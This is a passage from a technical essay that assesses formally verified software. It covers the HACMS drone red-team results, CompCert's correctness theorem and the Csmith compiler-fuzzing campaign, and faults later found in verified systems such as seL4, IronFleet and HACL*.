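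### Different accounts of the same vehicles

DARPA says that the system has never been hacked. Rockwell Collins, which helped build it, says only that the red team had found no significant exploitable vulnerability in the parts that HACMS protected. The red team was still working on its final assessment when the company wrote this.

The red team, Draper Laboratory, praises an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also reports that three categories of vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme.

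*Specification weaknesses* are cases in which the specification didn't match what people intuitively wanted. The red team got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence. It also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down.

*Communication weaknesses* were the most serious. Nearly every critical one in the original vehicles had a critical counterpart in the final vehicles. Draper doesn't blame the builders' tools for this, because DARPA had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope, and the tools were never claimed to provide proven cryptography.

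*Toolchain misuse* happens when people who aren't experts in a verification tool believe it guarantees more than it does. They may then leave a weakness unprotected.

Draper also says that the red team and the builders found and removed many other vulnerabilities during the programme. For instance, the red team found that an early version of the quadcopter's communication software was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. So the assessments turned up more vulnerabilities than a reader of Fisher and colleagues might think.

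These accounts mostly don't contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw and an exploit as an attack that uses flaws to gain unauthorised access, so a red team can find many vulnerabilities and still fail to take over the vehicle. Draper's summary also covers the ground vehicles, without specifying which vehicles had which communication weaknesses. Draper agrees with the builders on the point that matters most for verification. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it assessed in the final phase.

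The attackers never broke the protections that the builders had tried to verify, but they say they found critical problems elsewhere. "Never been hacked" is therefore a misleading summary of the programme, because readers could easily take it to mean that the vehicles had no serious weaknesses.

Fisher and colleagues say that the builders proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct, but Draper says that one of the aircraft violated its geofence. Draper doesn't name the aircraft, and both had geofences, so the violation may have happened on the quadcopter. If it was the helicopter, both statements could still be true, because the proof would show only that the software met its specification. Either way, the red team got an aircraft past a boundary its designers meant to enforce, and attributed the violation to the specification.

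### What the builders had not proved

The evidence that the new HACMS software was correct was much stronger for some parts than for others, although readers could easily conclude from the HACMS papers that the builders had proved all of it correct.

Most of the new application code was in Ivory. Ivory's rules are designed to prevent memory errors, but they don't ensure that a program does the right thing. A navigation program that turns left when it should turn right can still be memory-safe. Some of the rules can even hide a mistake. If an Ivory program calculates an array position that is too large, the position wraps round to one inside the array, so the program stays within the array's memory but may silently use the wrong element. Boeing's engineers warned that this could produce subtle errors that are hard to find.

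Even memory safety had less support than it seemed. Fisher and colleagues say that the builders proved the quadcopter's software memory-safe, but Rockwell Collins says that a formal proof that Ivory guarantees memory safety was still in progress in 2017. The compiler also inserted about 2,500 checks into the software for errors such as overflow and division by zero. The builders hoped to prove one day that these checks would never fail, but the automatic method they had tried could not handle a program of that size.

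One memory error did occur on the helicopter, because the Ivory compiler and another code generator defined the same data structure differently. A buffer inside it was 300 bytes long in the Ivory version and 67 bytes long in the other. One function reserved space for the shorter buffer, and another then filled 300 bytes with zeros, overwriting 233 bytes of other data. These included the address the program needed to return from the function, so the program crashed. The builders found the problem themselves. It was the same kind of error as in `clear`, although the code came from a language designed to make such errors impossible.

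The two aircraft also ran several different operating systems, with different proofs:

| Computer | Operating system | What the team had proved by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, mission computer | seL4 for 32-bit ARM, with virtual machines | The C code meets its specification |
| Quadcopter, flight computer | eChronos, a small real-time system | A model of its scheduler is correct; it provides no isolation |
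| Helicopter, mission computer | seL4 for Intel processors (Core i7) | The design meets the specification; the C proof was unfinished |
| Helicopter, flight computer | VxWorks, a commercial real-time system | Nothing |

Boeing replaced the old processor in the helicopter's mission computer with an Intel Core i7, because seL4 needs certain hardware features to run virtual machines. But in 2017 seL4's proof for Intel processors was incomplete. The team had shown that the detailed design refines the abstract specification, but the proof connecting that design to the C code still had what Rockwell Collins calls "a number of open assumptions". About half of the kernel's code differs between the ARM and Intel versions, so the finished ARM proof did not automatically apply to the Intel version.

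The kernel that flew on 9 February 2017 therefore did not have a complete proof of its C code. During the 2015 trial it probably had even less, because the Intel proof was a later addition to the project. Yet in its chapter on the helicopter, Rockwell Collins says that formal verification had removed the kernel's software defects as a target for attackers. That was true of the ARM version, if the assumptions held, but not yet of the Intel version used on the helicopter. Even the experts who built the system could mistake a proof of one version of seL4 for a proof of the version they were using.

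The security theorems raise a similar problem. Fisher and colleagues explain that seL4's separation properties allowed DARPA to give the attackers root access. But seL4's developers had proved those properties only for a version without virtual machines, and neither aircraft's version had a finished security proof by May 2026. The theorems may well be true of these versions too, since much of the design is the same.

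The gap in the proofs around direct memory access may have mattered in the root-access trial. The camera's Linux system had access to the low-level drivers for the camera and the Wi-Fi adapter. If any of the devices it controlled used direct memory access, an attacker with root access would have wanted to try exploiting it. The builders had written formal specifications of the hardware that restricts direct memory access, for both kinds of processor, but had not included that hardware in the proofs.

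The helicopter's flight computer could not run seL4 because the kernel did not support its PowerPC processor. Cofer and colleagues considered VxWorks acceptable there because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world. Boeing rewrote the parts of the flight software that receive outside data and kept the old C code for the innermost control loop, which seems a sensible use of limited effort. This design also means that the flight computer's safety depended heavily on the mission computer, whose kernel's proof was unfinished.

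No theorem covered a whole aircraft. The builders had proofs about the kernel, a check of the architecture, a language that prevents certain errors, and tools that generated the code to connect the components, but they had no proof that connected all of these. Cofer and colleagues say that most of the tool that assembled the final system was unverified, although the team did verify the communication code that the tool generated for seL4.

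The architecture proofs also had assumptions. Boeing wanted to guarantee that the helicopter obeys a navigation command only if it comes from a ground station with the right level of authority. The builders proved this with a tool called AGREE, which uses a contract for each component that states what the component requires from the others and what it guarantees in return. The proof modelled five components and assumed that no thread interrupts another, that the software packs and unpacks messages correctly, and that a new message overwrites an old one instead of joining a queue. If the real software broke one of these assumptions, the proof would not apply to it.

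Device drivers caused the most trouble. In Phase 2, a communication driver on the quadcopter did not clear an interrupt properly, so it kept recurring until the system failed. The fault appeared only under heavy load, and the team fixed it just two weeks before the demonstration. The kernel's proof could not have ruled out the mistake, because drivers run outside the kernel and the team had no accurate formal model of the devices.

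### What stopped the attackers?

Between the baseline and the final trials, the builders replaced processors, divided the software into separate components, rewrote much of it in a safer language, authenticated messages and put seL4 underneath the mission software. They also fixed the flaws that the red team reported. With so many other changes, the trials don't support crediting the proofs with the whole improvement.

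Authentication alone might have prevented the original hijacking of the quadcopter, because the attackers succeeded by sending commands that it should have ignored. Manufacturers can add authentication without formally verifying any software. In Phase 1, the attackers failed against a system that had authentication and code written in a safer language but did not run seL4. If HACMS had ended there, its success would have been evidence for good engineering and safe languages.

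The root-access trial is better evidence of the kernel's security. The attackers started inside the system, so authenticating radio messages could not keep them out. They could run any code they wanted, so the language the camera software was written in didn't matter. To reach the flight controls, they had to get past the kernel, exploit a flaw in another component through the narrow channel connecting them to it, or find a weakness in the hardware or the code that runs virtual machines. They failed to do any of these in six weeks.

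But this trial tested *isolation*, which doesn't require a proof. An unverified kernel with the same small design might also have withstood six weeks of attacks. No trial checked this by running the same components on a good unverified kernel and giving the attackers the same access and time. Ideally, several teams would have attacked both versions without knowing which was which.

The proof uncovered 144 defects, many of them dangerous, in C code that several groups were already using, which is some indirect evidence that it made a difference. An unverified kernel of the same kind would presumably contain similar mistakes, and attackers with the source code would have a reasonable chance of finding one.

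The helicopter trial makes it harder to credit the quadcopter's survival to its proof, because the helicopter's kernel also withstood attack even though the proof of its C code was unfinished. Perhaps the Intel version had few serious defects left, because its design was already verified and it shared a lot of code with the ARM version. Or perhaps it did contain exploitable defects and the attackers missed them. If a kernel with a finished proof and one with an unfinished proof both survive six weeks of attack by one team, the test is not sensitive enough to tell them apart, and the quadcopter's survival is only modest evidence for the value of its proof.

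I find the pattern of failures in Draper Laboratory's final assessment more persuasive than the fact that nobody took over an aircraft. The red team found critical flaws in the vehicles' communications, which the builders had not tried to verify, but none of the memory, arithmetic or isolation failures that the new methods were meant to prevent. A weak or lazy red team would probably have missed the communication flaws too.

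This comparison also has problems. The builders took the most care with the parts they verified, so those parts might have been better even without formal methods. Communications software may also be harder to get right. The absence of memory errors is due in large part to Ivory, whose restrictions resemble those of other safe languages such as Rust, rather than to machine-checked proofs of functional correctness. Csmith's tests of CompCert allow a cleaner comparison because a single tool searched for bugs in both the proved and unproved parts of one program.

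## CompCert and the Csmith fuzzing campaign

An optimising compiler translates a program and also rewrites it to run faster, for example by leaving out a calculation whose result the program never uses. Each kind of rewriting is safe only under certain conditions, and a compiler that gets a condition wrong can silently change what the program does.

Compiler bugs are a small risk for most software because developers test the compiled program, so their tests may expose the compiler's mistakes along with their own. But as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, the risk is larger for people who rely on a proof about their source code. Makers of safety-critical software have sometimes responded by turning off the optimiser and reading the assembly code by hand. CompCert's *Context and motivations* cites a 1995 survey that found faulty integer division in 12 of 20 commercial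 compilers. In a later study, all 13 compilers mishandled volatile variables, which programs use to communicate with devices.

### What the theorem promises

CompCert's theorem compares the observable behaviour of a source program S with that of the compiled program C. A behaviour consists of the program's input and output operations, in order, and whether the program stops normally, runs forever or "goes wrong", which means doing something the language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. Running time and memory use don't count as observable. The notation S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B.

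The strongest possible promise would be that the two programs have exactly the same behaviours:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

This is too strict. C lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, so a source program can have several permitted behaviours when the compiled program has only one. Optimisation can also remove errors. If S divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and then C doesn't go wrong where S would have. Leroy therefore uses a weaker property:

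S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

S is *safe* if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. In words, if the source program never does anything undefined, then the compiled program does only what the source program could have done. This is refinement again, but only for safe source programs.

The condition excludes a lot of real software. A program that can call the faulty version of `clear` with a start of 4,294,967,295 and a length of 2 isn't safe, so this property guarantees nothing about its compiled code. Somebody has to establish safety separately, by writing a proof about the source or analysing it with a tool. CompCert makes this slightly easier than the C standard does, because its formal definition of C defines some operations that the standard leaves undefined, including signed overflow.

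The theorem also applies only when the compiler produces code. CompCert may report an error, as it does for a function with more than four gigabytes of local variables. Leroy notes that a useless compiler that rejected every program would still count as verified. The theorem rules out silent mistakes, but ordinary testing must show that the compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

It is awkward to prove the property in this form, because the proof would have to start from the compiled program and work out which source behaviour it corresponds to. It is much easier to follow the source program and show that the compiled one keeps up:

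∀S, C, B ∉ Wrong, Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

Here Wrong is the set of behaviours that go wrong, and Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepts S and produces C. In general this is a weaker guarantee, since C could have behaviours that S lacks. But CompCert's assembly language is deterministic, so C has only one behaviour for given inputs. If S is safe, it has some behaviour B that doesn't go wrong. C must have B too, so C's only behaviour is one that S allows.

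For someone who has verified their source code, the theorem's useful consequence is that the compiled program meets the same specification, but the theorem is stronger than that. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program whose specification is "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program still meets the specification, but the compiler has violated the theorem. Because of this extra strength, a single proof works for every specification, so nobody has to redo it when an application's requirements change.

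### A chain of small translations

In 2009 the proved part of CompCert had 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between its subset of C and PowerPC assembly. The early passes remove features specific to C, the middle ones optimise, and the later ones assign registers, lay out memory and produce assembly code. Leroy could prove each pass separately and join the results, as with the layers of the seL4 proof.

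Register allocation is a good example. Before this pass, the program keeps its intermediate values in an unlimited supply of temporaries. A processor has only a small number of registers, so temporaries have to share them. At each point in the program, the compiler works out which temporaries are *live*, meaning that the program may still read their current values. Two temporaries that are live at the same time usually need different places. The compiler builds a graph that connects such pairs, then assigns each temporary a register or a memory slot, never giving two connected temporaries the same one.

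The method for choosing these places is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved. He instead proved the correctness of a simple checker that stops the compilation if two connected temporaries share a place. A bug in the unproved code can therefore make CompCert refuse a program or produce slower code, but it can't cause a miscompilation.

The rest of the proof follows the program before and after the pass, one step at a time, much as the seL4 proofs do. The two must always be at the same point in the program with the same contents in memory, and their values must satisfy

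R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every temporary r that is live at that point.

R(r) is the value of temporary r before the pass, φ(r) is the place the compiler chose for r, and R′ gives the contents of that place afterwards. The proof requires R(r) = R′(φ(r)) only for live temporaries, because temporaries can share a register, and a register can't hold two different values at once. It can ignore dead temporaries because the program will never read their old values. The rest of the proof checks that each kind of instruction preserves this relation.

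These proofs cover only part of the route from a C file to an executable. They begin after the compiler has turned the program's text into a tree and end with a similar tree for assembly code. The table shows their coverage in early 2011, at the end of the Csmith study, and what has changed since, according to CompCert's release history and current manual.

| Stage | Proved in early 2011? | Later changes |
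|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing: combining files, expanding macros | No | None |
| Parsing the text | No | Proved parser in version 2.3 (May 2014) |
| Checking types and simplifying the source | No | Proved type checker in version 2.5 (June 2015); simplification still unproved |
| C's implicit conversions between number types | Yes, but not in version 1.6 (January 2010) | None |
| Optimisation and translation to assembly | Yes | New passes, also proved |
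| Writing out the assembly text, assembling, linking | No | Still unproved, but a separate tool can check the result |

In the comments on *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a blog post about Csmith, one reader claimed that CompCert's proof covers only the "middle end", where most optimisation happens. Another replied that it covers everything from the stream of words and symbols in the source to the assembly tree. That was closer to the truth in 2019, but the proof covered less in 2011.

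The theorem also depends on the formal definitions of C and assembly, on Coq, and on the software that turns the compiler into a runnable program. Leroy wrote the proved passes in Coq's language, and a tool translates them into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. A bug in that tool or in the OCaml compiler could invalidate the guarantee. Leroy considers the formal definitions the most delicate assumption and Coq probably the least worrying.

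CompCert is an optimising compiler, though a modest one. On a small set of benchmarks in 2009, the code it generated ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, 7 per cent slower than GCC's at the first optimisation level, and 12 per cent slower than GCC's at the second. Leroy describes its techniques as textbook technology from the early 1990s.

### How Csmith writes a program

A fuzzer that fed random text to a compiler would test little except the parser, which would reject nearly all of it. Programs that merely look valid are not enough either, because the 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and two correct compilers can produce different results from a program with any of them. The standard also leaves 52 choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith's programs must avoid all undefined behaviour, and their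 results must not depend on any of those choices.

CompCert's theorem has almost the same requirement. A Csmith program is meant to be safe, so the theorem applies to it, and a wrong result would show that part of the compiler or one of its assumptions had failed.

Csmith is itself a substantial program, with about 40,000 lines of C++. It starts by inventing some data types and then builds the program from the top down. Yang and colleagues describe the process, which in simplified form repeats these steps:

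1. Csmith picks a kind of code, such as an assignment or a loop, from a table of probabilities. If the choice isn't allowed at that point, it picks again.
2. It picks the variables, functions and types that the code needs, or creates new ones.
3. It works out what each pointer could now point to.
4. It checks that the new code is safe. If not, it throws the code away and tries something else.

If Csmith generates `p + f()` and `f` might change `p`, the result could depend on whether the compiler reads `p` before or after calling `f`, so Csmith discards the call. Csmith can't rule out every problem while generating the program, so it also adds runtime safeguards. For example, it wraps arithmetic in small functions that prevent overflow, and it keeps array indexes within bounds.

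A line in a loop that writes through a pointer may be safe the first time round, but a later line in the loop might set that pointer to null, so that the program fails on the second round. Csmith therefore checks the whole loop again after generating it. If it finds a problem, it deletes code from the end until the program is safe.

Every test program computes a checksum of its non-pointer global variables and prints it before exiting. This reduces a long computation to one number that is easy to compare. About 10 per cent of the programs seem to run forever, so the testers set a time limit.

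In an experiment with crashes, Yang and colleagues found the most distinct errors with large programs, averaging 81 kilobytes. They suggest this is partly because a large program contains many combinations of language features.

### Finding a wrong result without knowing the right one

Csmith cannot predict the checksum, so the testers compared the results of several compilers. This method, *differential testing*, works only because each program has a single correct result.

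Here is the body of a short C function that exposed a real bug:

```c
signed char a = 1;
unsigned char b = 255;
return a > b;
```

C converts both values to ordinary integers before comparing them. Since 1 is not greater than 255, the function should return 0. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu 8.04.1 returned 1, even with optimisation off. It may have read the byte 255 as a signed number, in which case the same eight bits mean −1. A tester can notice the bug without knowing C's conversion rules, because other compilers return 0. Standard GCC didn't have the bug, so it presumably came from one of Ubuntu's many changes.

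A failing test usually starts as thousands of lines of meaningless code, and compiler developers reasonably ignore reports in that form. The testers had to cut each program down to a few lines that still triggered the bug. Automatic tools at the time often introduced undefined behaviour while shortening a program, so people did part of this work by hand.

### Three years of compiler bugs

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed at least once and silently miscompiled at least one valid program. The five commercial compilers each failed in both ways within a few hours. Of the reported bugs, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, meaning they would hold up a release. In *Random Testing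 of Open Source C Compilers*, Yang (2014) later put the total for GCC and LLVM at more than 450 after four and a quarter years.

Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle end, which optimises the code. Another 17 were in the back end, which produces instructions for a particular processor, and none were in the front end, which reads the source. The other 13 were unclassified.

A typical optimisation analyses the program, checks whether a change would be safe, and then makes the change. The most common cause of the bugs was a faulty safety check. For example, a compiler can shorten `(x == c1) || (x < c2)` to `x < c2` when the constant c1 is less than c2, because the second test then covers the first. One version of LLVM wrongly shortened `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3` because it compared the constants as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293. When x is 0, the original expression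 is true but the shortened one is false.

A machine-checked proof is well suited to catching this kind of mistake. To prove the optimisation correct, its author would have to show that whenever the check passes, the two expressions agree for every x. The proof would fail at x = 0, and the author would have to fix the check.

Yang and colleagues report that application developers independently ran into at least eight of the miscompilations that their random programs had exposed. They offer this as evidence that such bugs matter, even though nobody writes programs like these. A comment on *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* quotes a 2019 study by Marcozzi and others, who checked how often known bugs changed the compiled code of real software packages. Bugs found by Csmith and another fuzzer did so in 8 per cent of package builds, compared with 2 per cent for bugs that users had reported. A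 different binary doesn't always mean that the package misbehaves, but the unusual code that fuzzers produce does seem to reach parts of the compiler that ordinary programs use.

### What Csmith found in CompCert

Csmith also found faults in CompCert. Yang and colleagues describe three kinds.

The first kind consists of six miscompilations, all in the unproved front end. One affected a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1, but CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. The comparison should have been signed; in an unsigned comparison, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is larger than 1. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer moved C's implicit conversions into the proved part.

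The second kind, which accounted for two bugs, came from a gap in CompCert's formal definition of PowerPC assembly. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction stores that number in a 16-bit field, which only allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. The definition left out this limit on the assumption that the assembler would reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did, so users would have seen an error message instead of getting a faulty program. The proof was sound, but it relied on a definition that allowed values the real processor couldn't handle. If the assembler had silently truncated the number to 16 bits, the result would have been a miscompilation despite the proof.

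The third kind was a handful of crashes in the compiler itself. Yang and colleagues don't say which parts caused them. The crashes don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when CompCert produces code.

By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler Csmith's developers had tested in which the fuzzer could no longer find a miscompilation, after about six CPU-years of trying. They wrote that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent", and took this as a strong argument for developing optimisations together with proofs, because the developer must state each safety check explicitly and a machine confirms that it is sufficient.

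A clean result in 2011 is little evidence about the optimisations CompCert's developers added later. After version 2.0 came out in June 2013, John Regehr tested it with a million new Csmith programs. By then CompCert had a new register allocator, 64-bit integers and function inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Regehr compared it with recent versions of GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with their optimisers off, and he left CompCert's inlining off as well. CompCert had no failures, and GCC miscompiled one program. A few weeks later he ran another million programs through version 2.1 with a lot of inlining, and found no bugs in any of the three compilers.

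Leroy replied that Csmith had been a great help in developing CompCert. Inlining had taken some work to prove, but it has few special cases, and the proof covered them all once he had stated the right invariant. Supporting 64-bit integers was more painful because it added new cases almost everywhere. Csmith found several he had missed, which made the compiler stop with an internal error. The proof didn't catch these omissions because the theorem doesn't require the compiler to handle every case, but a fuzzer that tries many combinations of features will often run into them.

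### A cleaner comparison than HACMS

Csmith tested the proved and unproved parts of CompCert, along with ten other compilers. It found serious bugs in all ten, so it was not too weak to detect them. HACMS had no such comparison with rival systems.

Csmith found at least 49 bugs in GCC's middle end and none in its front end. In CompCert, it found six miscompilations in the front end and none in the optimisation passes. Csmith was better at testing the middle end, because Yang and colleagues had tuned about 80 probabilities by hand to exercise optimisers and had made little effort to vary the parts of a program that only a front end handles. The passes Leroy had proved correct therefore withstood Csmith's strongest testing, while the six miscompilations came from unproved code that it tested less well.

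One objection is that CompCert is simpler than its rivals. GCC performs many more optimisations, and each could introduce bugs. But simplicity alone didn't make other compilers reliable. TCC, a small compiler that hardly optimises, had many more bugs than GCC or LLVM. Csmith also found four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that occurred even with the optimisers off, and 11 of those 23 were miscompilations.

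Regehr's later tests make the objection harder to dismiss. By 2013, unoptimised GCC and Clang did almost as well as CompCert on a million Csmith programs, apparently because of years of testing and repair. But CompCert achieved its result while optimising. Regehr expected that GCC and Clang would still miscompile a few programs in every million with their optimisers on. Testing them that way would have been a fairer comparison, but he didn't do it in these tests.

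The comparison within CompCert also has a weakness. In 2009 its front end was based on CIL, a library written by other people, so the proved and unproved parts may have differed in more than whether they had a proof. Some of the six bugs may be better evidence about CIL than about what happens when a careful developer works without a proof. Still, careful programming alone can't easily explain the absence of middle-end bugs, since Csmith found such bugs in compilers by several strong teams. This is better evidence that proof removes real faults than anything in the HACMS trials.

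### What a million clean tests mean

As with the random tests of `clear`, a clean run limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. Suppose a compiler miscompiles a fraction p of the programs that Csmith generates. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

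n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. For a million tests, the bound is about three failures in a million.

One of Regehr's clean runs is overwhelming evidence that CompCert did better on Csmith's test programs than GCC 4.5.0, but only weak evidence that it did better than LLVM 2.8. In 2011, Yang and colleagues compiled a million programs with many versions of GCC and LLVM at five optimisation settings. GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled about 54 in a million. LLVM 2.8, whose developers had already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, miscompiled about two. A compiler with a true rate of two in a million would still get through a million tests without a failure about 13 per cent of the time.

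The six CPU-years were probably a stronger test. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of programs, but at 2 to 20 seconds per test, there would have been roughly 10 to 95 million. If all had tested one version and found no bugs, the bound would be between three in ten million and three in a hundred million. But CompCert changed during the campaign, and some tests did reveal bugs, so this is only a rough guide to how thorough the search was.

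The bound also assumes that the tests detect every failure, but a miscompilation that never affects the checksum would go unnoticed. More importantly, p is a rate among the programs that Csmith generates, so the bound doesn't apply to the features of C that Csmith left out. In 2011, these included floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, dynamic memory allocation and function pointers. Csmith's programs also didn't exercise all of the compilers' code. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 of them to GCC's own test suite, the share of GCC's lines that ran rose only from 75.1 to 75.6 per cent.

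Even among programs that Csmith could generate, the bound is an average over its particular mixture of code. A company compiling aircraft control software has one program, which was not drawn at random from that mixture. The clean tests are still a reason for confidence, because the program uses many of the same features, but they don't justify saying that it has at most a three-in-a-million chance of being miscompiled.

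As with `clear`, the bound doesn't help against an adversary who chooses the input, in this case the program being compiled. Suppose an optimisation fails only when an expression contains two particular 32-bit constants. If Csmith picked constants uniformly, it would match that pair once in 2^64 attempts, so no realistic campaign would find the bug. Someone who had read the compiler's source could write the expression in a minute and include it in a change submitted to a software project. Reviewers would see nothing wrong with the project's source, because the flaw would appear only in the compiled program.

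CompCert's theorem covers that program like any other, as long as the source is safe and the theorem's assumptions hold. An attacker who understood this would probably look for bugs in the unproved parts of the compiler rather than in the optimiser.

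## Faults later found in and around verified software

The attacks on the HACMS vehicles and the Csmith campaign were planned searches. Since then, users have run into faults in verified software, researchers have gone looking for them, and developers have noticed them while extending a proof. These findings cover more programs and more years than the planned searches, but nobody controlled how hard people looked or where. They are therefore better evidence of where verified software fails than of how often it fails.

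Most of these faults arose because the faulty code lay outside the proof, an assumption was false, the specification was incomplete or wrong, or the proof tools were faulty. It also matters whether the proved property failed in the running system, which can happen even when the theorem is true of the model.

### Code that nobody had proved

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs about the data that clients see. The hard part of such software is the protocol, the rules that keep servers consistent when messages arrive late and machines crash. The researchers read the code, tested it with a fuzzer that caused network and disk faults, and looked for bugs already known from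 unverified systems. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Nine of these could crash or hang a server, and five could make it return wrong results. Verdi, for example, erased its old data snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data.

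Chapar's protocol required a reliable network, but its servers used a network service that can drop or duplicate messages. A duplicate could replace newer data with older data, and a client might then see an answer without the question that prompted it. This violates causal consistency, which Chapar's developers had proved only for a reliable network.

One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify. A function generated directly from proved code ran out of stack memory and crashed when one of Verdi's servers had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the runtime underneath the code, but it could equally be attributed to a false assumption, because the proof did not limit how much stack memory the function could use.

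CompCert's later record is similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything the compiler's theorem assumes, in the official version and two variants. None of the problems it reports was in a proved part. Most were in the last step, where unproved code expands some shorthand instructions into real ones and prints the result as assembly text. On four kinds of processor, the shorthand for copying a block of memory could silently expand into wrong code because of a faulty check for whether operands shared a register. Another bug printed the arguments of some instructions in the wrong order.

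The executable could therefore do something that the source program didn't allow, which is what people use CompCert to prevent. The theorem remained true because it covers only the steps before expansion and printing. Monniaux and Boulmé blame a lack of systematic tests and tedious code with many special cases, and they recommend ordinary testing.

Csmith could easily have missed the bug with the wrong argument order. The bug appears only when a programmer explicitly uses a rare floating-point instruction, and Csmith generated no floating-point numbers in 2011. The developers of one variant, CompCert-KVX, later added Csmith and a second generator, YARPGen, to their test suite and compared the results with GCC's. The randomly generated programs exposed another mistake in the printing code, which in one case printed the instruction "and" instead of "nand".

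The main record of faults in seL4 is its developers' release notes. According to seL4 (2024), version 13.0.0 fixed a null pointer dereference that could crash the kernel on multicore Arm processors running virtual machines, a combination nobody had verified. A developer wrote on the seL4 mailing list (2024) that verifying this combination would have caught the bug, and that the bug would normally only halt the kernel. A halt could be disastrous on an aircraft. An earlier release corrected a memory calculation in seL4's start-up code, which is also unverified.

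The next major release fixed an older defect. In builds for Intel-type processors with virtual machine support, the kernel tracked its virtual processors incorrectly, and a program with the right capabilities could crash the kernel. The release notes (seL4, 2025) list versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 as affected, so the defect was present in ten major versions before someone at the company Neutrality reported it.

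The HACMS helicopter also ran seL4 on an Intel processor with virtual machines, so its kernel may have contained this defect while the red team was attacking it. The attackers might not have been able to exploit it, since a designer has little reason to give an untrusted guest system the necessary capabilities. Still, the example supports the suspicion that the trials could miss a serious mistake in an unverified version of the kernel.

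HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has been in ordinary use for nine years. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of its main developers, describes its faults in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). The project generates about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and adds about 1,800 lines of unproved C, just over one per cent of the total. Twice, the developers found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, typically on kinds of computer that the developers hadn't tested.

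### Hardware and time

A program running on seL4 can request that the kernel synchronize the processor's cache with main memory for a particular page. On 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel accepted some of these requests for pages that the program could only read, but the hardware did not permit the operation, and the kernel halted. Gerwin Klein wrote on the seL4 mailing list (2024) that the fault affected every version from 5.0.0 until the fix in 13.0.0.

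seL4 (2026) reports a similar fault on 32-bit Armv7 processors. The kernel did not check whether a page was still in use before operating on its cache, so the processor could raise an error inside the kernel. This is more troubling, because the only version of seL4 with the full set of proofs also runs on Armv7. The likely explanation is that the proofs take the effects of cache operations on trust and so miss cases in which the processor rejects one. If so, and if the fault affected that version, the theorem was still true of the model, but its promise that the kernel never crashes failed on the real chip.

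CompCert-KVX's developers made a subtler mistake in modeling a load instruction that returns zero for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. In their formal model, the instruction returned zero for every address that C forbids. But the processor checks whole pages of memory, so it can accept an address just past the end of an array, which C forbids, and return whatever is stored there. The developers corrected the model, and Monniaux and Boulmé don't report any program that the compiler mistranslated because of the error.

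Spectre exploits the processor's guesses about what a program will do next. It is a more serious failure of the hardware assumption because it can work even when the program's code is correct at every step. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies to a model without a cache or a clock, so a secret can leak through the real cache even though the theorem is true. Spectre is no reason to prefer an unverified kernel, since it affects those too.

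Programmers try to write cryptographic software in "constant-time" code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret key, so that an attacker can't learn the key by timing it. But Bhargavan warns that clever compilers can make such code branch on the secret. CompCert's theorem doesn't rule out this change either, because it doesn't cover running time. Tools such as Jasmin and Vale can rule out some of these leaks in assembly code, but Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, doesn't offer that guarantee for the compiled version of its newer library, libcrux.

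### Specifications that permit the wrong thing

Two of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in specifications. In one, IronFleet's servers filtered out duplicate requests, so a request sent twice took effect only once, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the application could do the filtering. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug, because most people who use such a library would expect the guarantee.

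The other bug was in an example client program for Chapar. A check that should have detected inconsistent data repeated the condition the program had just tested, so it always passed. In both cases the servers behaved correctly, but verification would not have detected incorrect behavior.

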